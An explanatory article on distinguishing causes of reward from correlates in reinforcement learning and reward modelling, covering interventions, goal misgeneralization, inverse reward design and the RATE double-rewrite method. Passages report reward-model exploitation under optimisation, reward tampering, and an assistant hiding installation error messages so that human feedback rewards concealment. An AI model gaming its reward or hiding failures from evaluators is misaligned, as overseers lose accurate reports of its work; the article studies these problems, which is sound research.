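# Active intervention and exploration to distinguish the causes of reward from its correlates

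## Why observation alone cannot separate causes of reward from correlates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Several things often change together in the program's experience, and it is then impossible to tell from its records which of them the reward depends on. To find out whether a correlation is causal, scientists usually run an experiment in which they change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. Active intervention uses the same method to find what the reward depends on.

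The agent is the program that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A feature is any property of a situation that can vary, such as whether a porch light is on. A feature is a cause of reward if changing it while keeping the other candidate features fixed changes the reward in at least some situation. A correlate goes together with reward in the data but is not a cause of it. Causal confusion, also called causal misidentification, occurs when a learner relies on a correlate instead of a cause.

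A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The variables with arrows into the reward are its parents. A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive ones correlate with poor recovery, because the patients' earlier health affects both which treatment they get and how well they recover.

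### Seeing a value and setting it

The same survey illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with the barometer on an espresso machine. While the barometer works, its reading accurately indicates the pressure in the boiler, but breaking it and forcing the needle to zero does not change that pressure. P(Y | X = x) describes Y in the cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) describes Y after someone has set X to x from outside, so that X's usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into X and leaves the others unchanged.

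The two quantities can rank treatments in opposite orders. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hypothetical clinic with two treatments, A and B. The patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors give A to everyone at 0.8 or above and B to the rest. A patient on A recovers if their age is below 0.4, and a patient on B only if it is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is a positive number smaller than 0.4. So A is the better treatment. But everyone who receives A is too old to recover on either treatment, so the recorded recovery rate is zero for A and 0.5 − 1.25Δ for B. With Δ = 0.1, the recorded rates are 0% for A and 37.5% for B, but A would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and B would cure 30%. An agent that relied on these records, with the ages missing, would choose the worse treatment, and more records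 of the same kind would only make it more confident in that choice.

### The parcel and the porch light

A hypothetical delivery robot shows the problem in a simple form. The robot receives a reward in some situations and not in others. The variable M is 1 when a parcel is on the mat and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 when the porch light is on and 0 otherwise. In everything the robot has met so far, (M, L) has been either (1,1), with a reward, or (0,0), without one. The robot may make its deliveries only on the evening round, when a timer has the light on, which would make the time of day a confounder. Nobody has told the robot which feature matters.

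A rule for the reward must assign yes or no to each of four possible situations. The data determine two of these answers and leave the other two open, so four different rules fit the data.

| Rule for the reward | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | no | yes | no | yes |
| L | no | no | yes | yes |
| M and L | no | no | no | yes |
| M or L | no | yes | yes | yes |

Observing another thousand evenings of the same kind would not eliminate any of the four rules, because each one correctly predicts the reward on every such evening. The data are equally probable under all four rules, so the Bayesian odds between them remain what they were before the first delivery. This is still true if the reward is noisy, as long as the noise works the same way under every rule.

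More data removes coincidental correlations but not systematic ones, and the two are easy to confuse. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows that an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that behaves like a coin toss has a 2^(1−k) chance of taking the same value in all of k positive examples, which is 1 in 512 for ten examples. The porch light's correlation persists however many evenings are observed, because the timer turns the light on every evening.

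Now suppose someone switches the light off while the parcel lies on the mat, do(M = 1, L = 0). If a reward arrives, the parcel is a cause, because there was no reward at (0,0), when the light was also off. The rules "M" and "M or L" remain possible. If no reward arrives, the light is a cause, because there was a reward at (1,1), when the parcel was also in place. The rules "L" and "M and L" then remain possible. In either case, trying (0,1), a lit porch with an empty mat, shows whether the other feature matters too and leaves exactly one rule.

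The number of rules that fit the data grows very quickly with the number of features. With n features that always agree, there are 2^n possible situations, and the data contain only two of them. A rule could predict reward or no reward in each of the other 2^n − 2, so 2^(2^n − 2) yes-or-no rules fit: 4 for two features, 64 for three, 16,384 for four and more than a billion for five. This counts every possible rule. A learner that assumed the reward tracks one of the features would have only n candidates, but that assumption would have to come from outside the data.

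Elias Bareinboim and co-authors proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data underdetermine the effects of interventions, as they do on the porch. Both *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) and *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) draw on this theorem. In the models that the second paper studies, the gap in information between observing and intervening grows with the square of the number of variables, even with infinite observational data. Kaddour and colleagues explain that someone who knows the causal graph and has measured every confounder can still compute the effect of an intervention from observations. But this would fail on the porch, because the records contain no dark porch with a parcel, and no statistical adjustment can recover the reward for one from them.

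In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which learn from judgments to score behaviour so that the score can serve as reward. Each judgment compared two runs of a simulated robot arm handling one of two cubes, and the preferred run was always the one with the larger cube. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red. A standard reward model working from camera images chose correctly in 83% of new comparisons of the same kind, but in only 17% when the colours were swapped. In a pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5%.

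When the model in the same experiment received a list of each cube's size, colour and position instead of an image, its accuracy under the swap fell from 98% to 54% on picking but only from 100% to 98.7% on pushing. Size and colour agreed perfectly in both sets of training data, so the data could not determine which feature the model would use. In such cases, the
 built-in biases of the model and the training method decide, and they sometimes happen to favour the right feature. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise attributes the learning of a wrong goal mostly to such biases.

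Extra comparisons helped little. When Hwang and colleagues increased the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task for a standard model that learned picking and placing together, its accuracy under swapped colours rose from 57% to 69% on picking and from 67% to 77% on placing. The design may partly explain this modest gain, because the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, so the pooled data contained a clue that the porch records lack.

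### When exceptions exist but are rare

Outside constructed examples, a correlate rarely agrees perfectly with reward. Bulbs fail, and the robot occasionally leaves a parcel in the dark. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) accordingly sets up some of its training tasks so that the misleading pattern holds 90% of the time. In one, an agent must fetch a key, and most of the keys are yellow.

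In principle the exceptions are enough. A night with a blown bulb is the (1,0) test, free of charge. The trouble is what the learner does with it. The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the smallest average error over the pooled data,

(1/n) Σ loss(prediction for example i, correct answer for example i),

and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) identifies this averaging as the weak point, because any correlation in the pool that lowers the average is worth using. Say the robot has 1,000 records and in 10 of them the light and the parcel disagree. If the parcel is the true cause, a model that looks only at the light is wrong 10 times, an error of 1%. Training that stops at 99% accuracy never has to deal with those ten nights.

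*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem about policies. The true goal is what the designer wants pursued, and a proxy goal is another goal that calls for the same behaviour in most training situations. A distinguishing situation is one in which pursuing the proxy earns less of the true reward. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and distinguishing situations make up a share α of training. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, and does as well as possible wherever the two goals agree, then has an average true reward at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it accepts this one whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

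A learner with plenty of capacity can fail to discover the real cause of reward because it memorises the exceptions instead. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, examined when this happens. In their artificial data, a spurious feature agreed with the correct answer 90% of the time and was easier to learn than a core feature that always tracked the answer. The learner picked up the spurious feature first and got the majority of examples right, so most of the remaining error came from the exceptions. If the examples carried no individual detail, the learner could fix those errors only by shifting to the core feature, and it did. If each example also carried its own random detail, the learner memorised the exceptions one by one and its training error dropped to zero, which left no error to drive further learning. For the robot, this would mean memorising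 that a reward came on the 14th of March and continuing to rely on the light.

Bayat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the size and noise of the data, a simple linear model answers every training example correctly yet labels new examples purely by the spurious feature. The pattern also appears with real images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a model trained in the standard way reached 95.6% accuracy on average but 47.2% on its worst group. Giving the rare groups more weight could correct this, but it requires knowing which examples belong to them. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that in many real datasets nobody has labelled the groups or knows how they formed.

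### Why the error stays hidden until conditions shift

A test set drawn from the same conditions as the training data contains the same correlation, so a model that relies on the correlate passes. The robot that follows the light works correctly on its evening round but fails on a daytime round, where parcels and lights no longer occur together. A policy that loses 1% of the reward when 1% of situations distinguish the cause from the correlate can lose 90% when 90% of them do. In an example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a simulated mouse heads for the corner where the cheese usually was.

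Sometimes an agent's score barely changes even when a correlation it learned in training no longer holds. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent with access to web search and a Python interpreter on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In one training run, they put an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index label in front of every factual question. They then tested the agent on school-level mathematics problems, for which search is useless, with and without the tag. The agent searched on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the untagged ones. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only final answers would have revealed almost nothing. Tags suggesting computer code, attached to the mathematics problems, produced no comparable habit of needless Python calls. The agent had made little progress on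 the mathematics in training, and shortcuts formed only for the tool it had learned to use well.

The agent itself can also shift the conditions, so a reward model that is accurate on existing data can fail once an agent optimises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on more than 52,000 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The models' scores ranked unseen comparisons correctly 93% to 98% of the time, but policies trained to maximise those scores succeeded in only 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward. In the task with 60% success, the robot fed a patient. Nearly all the example runs approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth carries the same information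 as the distance. The learned reward used the signed difference, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. Optimisation therefore pushed the robot into that region, which few if any of the examples had covered.

### Who can intervene

A reinforcement-learning agent acts, and Bareinboim and colleagues treat each action as an intervention. But an agent sets only its own actions. The robot controls where the parcel goes but not the light, which is on a timer. If the robot's policy keeps it on the evening round, it can intervene thousands of times and only observe (1,1).

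The designer, an expert or the agent has to produce the missing situations. The designer can vary the training environment or rewrite the material to be scored. An expert can imagine the situations, as a driver can tell you whether she would still brake if the brake light on the dashboard were covered. The agent can intervene directly by switching off the light. If five binary features always agree and we assume nothing about the form of the rule, 30 situations remain untried, so the number of interventions a method needs matters a great deal. The risk they carry also matters, since a robot that switches off porch lights to learn about them is experimenting with someone's property.

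## What it means for a feature to cause reward

Suppose the designer rewards the delivery robot whenever a doorbell camera's picture shows a parcel on the mat. To test the porch light at night, someone leaves the parcel in place and switches the light off, do(M = 1, L = 0). The picture is black, so no reward arrives. A lit porch with an empty mat also produces no reward. The reward therefore follows the rule "M and L", which makes the porch light a cause of reward even though the designer only wants parcels delivered.

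The experiment was sound, but "cause of reward" has three meanings, which often coincide but do not here. It can mean a cause of the reward signal, the number the robot receives. It can mean an input to the reward rule as written, which on this porch is only the picture. Or it can mean something the designer cares about. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the observed reward from the intended one and point out that a reward rule usually relies on an assumed relationship between its input and the features of the world that matter for the task. The camera rule relies on a parcel on the mat showing up in the picture.

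| Feature | Changes the signal | Input to the written rule | Matters to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel on the mat | yes, if the light is on | only through the picture | yes |
| Porch light | yes, if a parcel is there | only through the picture | no |
| What the picture shows | yes | yes | no |
| Whether the contents are intact | no | no | yes |

No experiment with the camera could show that the designer cares about the parcels' contents, because the signal would be the same even if the robot dropped every parcel down the steps before placing it on the mat.

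### Direct, indirect and joint causes

Whether a feature counts as a cause also depends on which other features the experimenter holds fixed. If someone feeds the rule a stored picture of a parcel, switching the light no longer changes the reward, because the light affects the reward only through the picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines a direct cause as one that still changes the outcome when interventions hold every other variable in the system fixed. The system consists of the variables the experimenter has listed, so the light is a direct cause if the list contains only the light and the parcel, and an indirect one if it also contains the picture.

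A total cause changes the outcome when the experimenter changes it and lets everything else respond. A direct cause need not be a total cause. Suppose each extra unit of speed earns a robot 2 points because it arrives sooner, but also uses 2 units of battery, each of which reduces the reward by 1 point. Speeding up then changes the reward by 2 − 2 = 0. An experimenter who varied only the speed would conclude that it was irrelevant, but one who also held the battery level fixed would find an effect of 2 points per unit.

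In a game where opening a chest earns a reward, the key is an indirect cause of the reward, because having it earns nothing unless the player opens the chest. A learner that has to plan must take the key into account, even though it could recognise rewarding situations without doing so. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) separates the variables that the reward is a function of from their causal ancestors, which are all the variables with a path of arrows leading to them in the causal graph. It proves that a description of the world that includes both groups keeps everything needed to predict future reward.

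Effects of reward are easy to mistake for causes. If the robot's control panel chimes whenever a reward arrives and at no other time, a model trained on the records could predict reward very well from the chime, but playing the chime by hand would not produce any reward.

Some features affect reward only in combination. Under the rule "M and L", switching the light on while the mat is empty doesn't change the reward, so testing the light only in that situation would wrongly suggest that it isn't a cause. Under "M or L", when both features are present, removing either one alone leaves the reward in place, so neither looks like a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in genetics, where a backup gene takes over when the first is inactive. To detect the first gene's effect, a geneticist has to disable the backup and then vary the first gene. A feature therefore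 counts as a cause of reward if changing it changes the reward in at least one situation.

### Which outcome the experiment measures

Some experiments that look for the causes of reward measure something other than reward. In imitation learning, where a program copies an expert, the measured outcome is the expert's action. A pedestrian causes a driver to brake, but a habit unrelated to driving well may also cause braking.

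When people compare two pieces of behaviour, the outcome is a preference label. Tien and colleagues draw a causal graph in which the label depends on both the true reward and the person's own bias and noise, so a feature can change the label without changing the true reward. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) adds a confounder, the user's expertise, which may influence both which answers they see and which they prefer. If experts asked questions that drew technical answers, and also liked technical answers, the records would make technical language look better for users in general than it is.

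*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tests what causes a reward model to score one answer to a question higher than another. A language model proposes a behaviour that might explain the gap, such as breaking a process into steps. Another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as it can. The proposal passes if the reward model then gives the lower-scoring answer a higher score than before and the higher-scoring answer a lower one. For one reward model, 36% of the proposals from GPT-4o passed, compared with 48% of those from the best explainer that He and colleagues trained. A clumsy edit could also make a correct proposal fail.

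A proposal that passes identifies a feature that changes the score, which may or may not be a fault. One reward model favoured both answers in ordered steps and a friendly, validating tone. To decide which preferences were suspect, He and colleagues had to judge separately which behaviours had little to do with the quality of an answer, and they used another language model, GPT-5.5, to help. One of the six behaviours they flagged as suspect is adding precise uncertainty ranges. A range with no basis is padding, but a well-founded one improves many answers, and the change in score doesn't distinguish between them.

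*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often favour long answers regardless of how helpful they are, and can also favour exclamation marks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares such preferences with people's. It exaggerates one feature of an answer, collects human judgments on 100 pairs of original and exaggerated answers for each feature, and measures how often the model disagrees with the human majority.

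The word "causal" can also express an assumption. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the answer's "causal attributes", which are qualities such as factuality and relevance. A language model names these attributes. They are causal in the sense that people care about them, but no intervention on people's judgments has established that they are causes.

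### From the signal to the designer's intent

To get from an experiment to what the designer wants, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. An intervention on a feature shows only whether the measured outcome depends on that feature.
2. The measured outcome is a reward signal, a score, an action or a judgment.
3. In the situations compared, the measured outcome changes exactly as the designer's true reward does.
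4. Therefore the intervention shows whether the true reward depends on the feature.

It is hard to dispute the first two premises. The weak point is the assumption that the measurement stays reliable when someone alters the situation. Write R for the measured reward, R* for the reward the designer intends, and e = R − R* for the error. Then

R(after) − R(before) = [R*(after) − R*(before)] + [e(after) − e(before)].

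The experiment measures the left side, the change in R. This equals the change the designer cares about only if the error is the same before and after. A camera that always gave one point too much would not distort the measurement. On the porch, R* is 1 whether the light is on or off, because the parcel is there both times, but R drops from 1 to 0. The change in the error, from 0 to −1, accounts for the whole measured effect of the light.

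Active intervention relies on the reward in situations where the designer is least likely to have checked it, because interventions are most informative in situations that the training data lack. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who want agents to train in distinguishing situations, explicitly assume that the reward signal is reliable there, but they concede that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. The signal can fail even if the agent doesn't tamper with it, for example because of a blown bulb.

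### A written reward as evidence of intent

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets that evidence in light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to better behaviour, by her true standards, in the training environment.

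In their model, the reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts the features along the route (so many cells of grass, so many of dirt) and w gives each feature a weight. The designer's true weights are w*, but she writes down w̃. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts that a robot following w̃ would produce in the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*, training environment) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w*.

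Suppose the training map contains no lava. The lava count in φ̃ is then zero whatever reward the designer writes, so the true weight on lava always multiplies zero. w̃ is equally likely under two candidates for w* that differ only in their weight on lava, so it is not evidence for one over the other, just as the evening records were not evidence for any of the four porch rules over the rest. Even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero, that is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

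Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where 5% of the cells were lava, which the training maps lacked. Their cautious robot sampled possible true rewards and chose a route that did well even under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. In another test, which resembles the porch, two sensors agreed about the terrain throughout training, but at test time some new cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A literal robot could head for these cells if the written reward relied on the sensor that registered them as the target. The cautious robot treated a reward based on the other sensor as equally likely, so it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

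The same reasoning applies to the dark porch. If the designer had only lit porches in mind, a rule that also rewarded parcels in the dark would have led to the same deliveries. The robot can therefore learn how her rule works from the missing reward after do(M = 1, L = 0), but not whether she wants the light on.

This depends on knowing which situations she considered. Perhaps she thought about dark porches and meant the rule to give no reward there because someone might trip over the parcel. The robot would then be ignoring a real instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their robot avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, and that their model of the designer's mistakes leaves out systematic bias.

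The designer can provide a wider range of evidence by considering more situations. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), she writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these rewards, treating each as a separate observation of what she wants. One of the environments could be a dark porch. She may still be unable to write down what she wants, because a rule for this camera can refer only to pictures. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows for this by letting the set of possible true rewards differ from the set of rewards she can write.

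### Asking a human directly

The obvious response is to ask the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key. If someone asks her whether a parcel left on a dark porch counts as delivered, she can say yes, and the camera no longer matters.

But her answer is also a measurement, and it can fail for the same reason as the camera. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse people who judge an agent after seeing only part of what happened. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A person who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or concealed a failed installation. If she assumes nothing went wrong, her feedback rewards hiding errors, because hiding the message raises her opinion of the assistant without fixing the installation.

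Correctly modelling what the person can see does not always solve the problem. Say the designer has to rate a black photograph of the porch. She values a dark porch with a parcel at a and one without at b, and she believes with probability p that a parcel is there. Her rating then reflects

pa + (1 − p)b.

If p is 0.5, a designer who wants the parcel there (a = 1, b = 0) gives a black photograph the same rating as one who wants the mat empty (a = 0, b = 1), so the robot can't tell them apart from any number of these ratings, even if it knows p exactly. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. They prove that it vanishes in some cases but in others is large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret, which is the reward lost by not acting optimally.

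Describing the scene in words, with the parcel there and the light off, avoids the problem that a photograph would be black. This works only if the description includes everything she would care about, she can judge a situation she has only imagined, and her approval matches what she wants. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a person who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses key points.

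Comparing her answers with the camera's signal would reveal the failure on the dark porch, where she says yes but the camera gives no reward. The comparison would miss a neatly wrapped empty box on a lit mat, because the camera would give a reward and anyone judging from its pictures would also say yes.

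## Changing one feature without changing others

Whoever tests the porch light has to get it dark without disturbing anything else that the reward depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four conditions for an ideal intervention, an act I that changes a feature X to find out whether X affects an outcome Y:

1. I alone determines the value of X.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
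3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that X itself acts through.

In the porch example, condition 1 requires overriding the timer, which would otherwise turn the light back on. A drug trial violates condition 2 if the drug has no effect and patients recover because receiving a treatment encourages them. Condition 3 fails if an experimenter sets a barometer's needle according to the air pressure, because the needle then still predicts storms even though she is moving it by hand.

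These conditions are themselves about causes, so an experimenter must already know something about how her action works to run a clean experiment. For instance, she must know that pressing the switch does not move the parcel. She does not need to know whether the light affects the reward, which is what she is trying to find out.

### Hard and soft interventions

*Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2006) distinguishes hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention replaces P(X | causes of X) with a distribution that the experimenter chooses, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. Keeping the light off is a hard intervention that gives one value probability 1. Tossing a coin every evening to decide whether the light is on is also a hard intervention, and it guarantees condition 3 because nothing about the porch influences the coin. If the experimenter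 chose the dark evenings herself, she might choose the quiet ones.

A soft intervention changes how X responds to its causes, but X still depends on them. Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of income. Assigning people incomes at random would be very expensive, and it would be unethical if some of them received too little to live on. Adding $10,000 a year to what people already earn is feasible, but their income still depends on their education and their parents.

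A soft intervention doesn't remove confounding, because the old causes still operate. Suppose the robot makes half of its rounds in the evening and half during the day. The timer keeps the light on every evening and off during the day, and the customer is home every evening and never during the day. The reward depends only on whether she is home, so the light has no effect on it.

If a coin flip decides whether the light is on in each round, half of the lit rounds and half of the dark ones fall in the evening. The reward follows 50% of each, so the light correctly looks irrelevant. If the designer instead fits a faulty bulb that fails on one evening in five, every lit round is still an evening round, and the reward follows all of them. Dark evenings make up 10% of all rounds, and daytime rounds, when the light is also off, make up 50%, so the reward follows only one dark round in six. Comparing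 lit with dark rounds would wrongly suggest that the light matters a great deal.

Comparing the rounds before the designer fitted the faulty bulb with the rounds after still gives the right answer. The reward arrives on 50% of rounds in both periods, so changing the light's behaviour did not change how often the reward arrives. Eberhardt and Scheines make the same point in general terms: if X does not affect Y, a soft intervention on X will not correlate with Y, even when a hidden common cause links the two. They also show that this strategy can fail in larger systems. With three variables and a hidden common cause behind each pair, soft interventions on all three are not always enough to distinguish two causal graphs.

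Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) point out in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that a hard intervention that randomises a variable reveals what the variable influences but hides what influences it. Someone who learned about the porch only from coin-toss evenings would never discover the timer.

An experimenter can also intervene on several features at once. If separate coin flips determine the parcel and the light, each of the four situations on the porch occurs in about a quarter of the rounds, which is enough to identify the rule for the reward. The experiment would not reveal whether the parcel affects the light, say through a motion sensor, because the coin flips remove any link between them. This matters little if the reward is the only outcome of interest. The coins have to be separate because a single coin for both features would produce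 only (1,1) and (0,0), the two situations the robot already knew.

### Off-target changes

Suppose the designer replaces the doorbell camera with one that can see in the dark, but an electrician wires it to the same switch as the lamp. She leaves a parcel on the mat and turns off the light. This also cuts power to the camera, so no reward arrives, and she would wrongly conclude that the light is a cause of reward. Her action caused an off-target change, which is an unintended effect on another feature. Philosophers call such an action fat-handed.

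The measured change in reward is then a sum,

change in reward = effect of the light + effect of the off-target change,

When one switch cuts the power to two devices, the resulting change in reward is the sum of their separate effects, or something more complicated if the two interact. The experiment measures only the total. Repeating it doesn't separate the two effects, and neither does tossing a coin to decide whether to press the switch, because each press still cuts the power to both devices.

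An off-target change differs from an ordinary consequence of the feature because the feature doesn't cause it. With the old camera, turning off the light made the picture black, and the missing reward was a real effect of the light. With the new camera, the picture also goes black, but the loss of light isn't the cause. To tell these cases apart, the designer can set the same feature in another way. If she puts a hood over the lamp and the reward arrives, at least one of her two methods changed something besides the light.

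Sometimes there is no way to change one feature without changing others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the moon's pull on the tides. Any physical process that moved the moon might need some other massive object, whose own gravity would also affect the tides. Newton's theory still lets a physicist calculate what would happen if only the moon moved, but someone investigating an unfamiliar reward usually has no such theory.

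### Features that cannot be changed separately

In other cases the problem is the choice of features. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which in the textbook example prevents it. Nobody can raise the total without changing at least one of them, so total cholesterol has no single effect on risk. If raising LDL by 10 units adds 2 points to a patient's risk and raising HDL by 10 units removes 2, then raising the total by 10 may increase the risk, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much each kind changes.

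The intervention method therefore requires features that can vary independently, at least over some range. A designer who lists "parcel on the mat" and "light on" has such features. A program that works from images has to extract its own, and if each of them mixes the parcel with the light, setting one does not correspond to changing only the parcel or only the light on the porch.

An intervention can also change what a sensor shows without changing the world. For example, a photograph of a parcel taped over the camera would earn a reward even though no parcel was delivered. Similarly, an edit meant to make an answer more accurate can change only the words, and whether the new words are true depends on facts outside the text. Adding a confident tone and a precise date may only make the answer appear more accurate.

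### Length and helpfulness in a reward model

All of these difficulties are worse with reward models for language models. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to long, helpful answers, and its developers want to know whether it responds to length or helpfulness. They cut a 300-word answer to 100 words, and the score falls. But the cut also removed a warning and a worked example, so the lower score could be due to either the length or the missing content.

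In principle, the developers could separate length from the number of facts with four versions of the answer, as on the porch: three facts in 100 words, three facts in 300 words, one fact in 100 and one fact in 300. This works only within limits, since nobody can fit thirty facts into twenty words. "Helpfulness" is also ambiguous in the way total cholesterol is, because an editor can raise it by adding information, correcting an error or getting to the point sooner. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, accept that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable. They note that the instructions "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" produce different interventions.

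Reber and colleagues start from the simplest way to measure whether a reward model responds to an attribute W, such as positive sentiment. It takes a collection of answers and computes

average score of answers with W − average score of answers without W.

This only measures a correlation. If the negative answers in the collection happen to contain more typing errors, the difference includes the effect of the errors. The quantity they want is the average of

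R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)),

where R is the reward model's score, x is the question, and y(1) and y(0) are two versions of the same answer that differ only in W. The collection contains at most one version of each answer, so a language model has to write the other.

A language model told to change only the sentiment of a text will often change other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which did their rewriting, corrected spelling mistakes without being asked. Someone comparing the original with the rewrite would then attribute the effect of the spelling to the sentiment.

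### Rewriting twice

The solution in *RATE* is to introduce the same unwanted changes on both sides of the comparison:

1. Take an answer and record whether it has the attribute.
2. Have the language model rewrite it with the attribute reversed, changing nothing else.
3. Have the language model rewrite that version to restore the attribute.
4. Score the two rewritten versions, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
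5. Average these differences over all the answers.

The method never uses the original answer's score. In one example, Reber and colleagues tested the attribute "starts with a vowel", which should not affect reward, on a misspelled film review. The original began with "It" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great", had correct spelling and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with "It" again, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

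To prove that this works on average, Reber and colleagues make two assumptions. Write ξ for the features that rewriting may disturb, such as spelling, and Z for those it leaves alone, such as the topic. One assumption is that the score is a sum of two parts,

R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ),

(both parts may also depend on the question). The other is that the disturbed features follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes. If ξ′ and ξ″ are their values after the first and second rewrites of an answer that began with the attribute, the measured difference is

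A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + B(ξ″) − B(ξ′).

The last two terms have the same average, so they cancel, leaving the effect of the attribute. A single rewrite also leaves B(ξ) − B(ξ′), where ξ is the original spelling, and this difference does not average to zero if the rewriter tends to clean up the text.

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typing errors only to reviews that start with a vowel. As they misspelled a larger share of the words, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison showed a strong effect of length on the classifier's output. The single rewrite's estimate drifted in the negative direction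 as the correlation grew, and the double rewrite again gave an estimate near zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may come mostly from how people measured it. The company NCSOFT designed one model to correct the biases of an earlier reward model, including its preference for length. By the double-rewrite measure, it improved less on length than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

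Length is also where I would trust the cancellation least if the rewriter could add and remove content. Suppose a reward model ignores length but gives 1 point for a worked example, and the rewriter adds an example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes it whenever it shortens one. Every long version then has an example and no short version does, so the double rewrite attributes 1 point to length. Spelling cancels because the rewriter corrects it in both directions, whereas it adds the example in one direction and removes it in the other.

 

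Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether errors cancel by varying the correlations in the data and seeing whether the estimate changes. That check would miss the error in the worked example, which adds the same 1 point in every dataset. But lost content would exaggerate the effect of length, so it does not explain why the double rewrite found less length bias than the simple comparison. Padding might explain it, if the rewriter lengthened answers with repetition that the reward model scored lower.

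The assumption that the score is a sum also affects whether the result applies to human writing. GPT-4o wrote both texts in the comparison, so the method measures an attribute's effect among texts in GPT-4o's style. The effect is the same for human writing if the two parts of the score add up, but not if a reward model penalises a rude tone more heavily in polished prose than in clumsy prose.

### Training on edited pairs

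*RATE* measures a finished reward model without changing it. Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, uses rewriting to train a better one. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, then rewrites answers to change one quality at a time. For example, it might make a weak answer more factually accurate or a good answer less relevant. Each original and its rewrite form a training pair, with the better version labeled as the winner.

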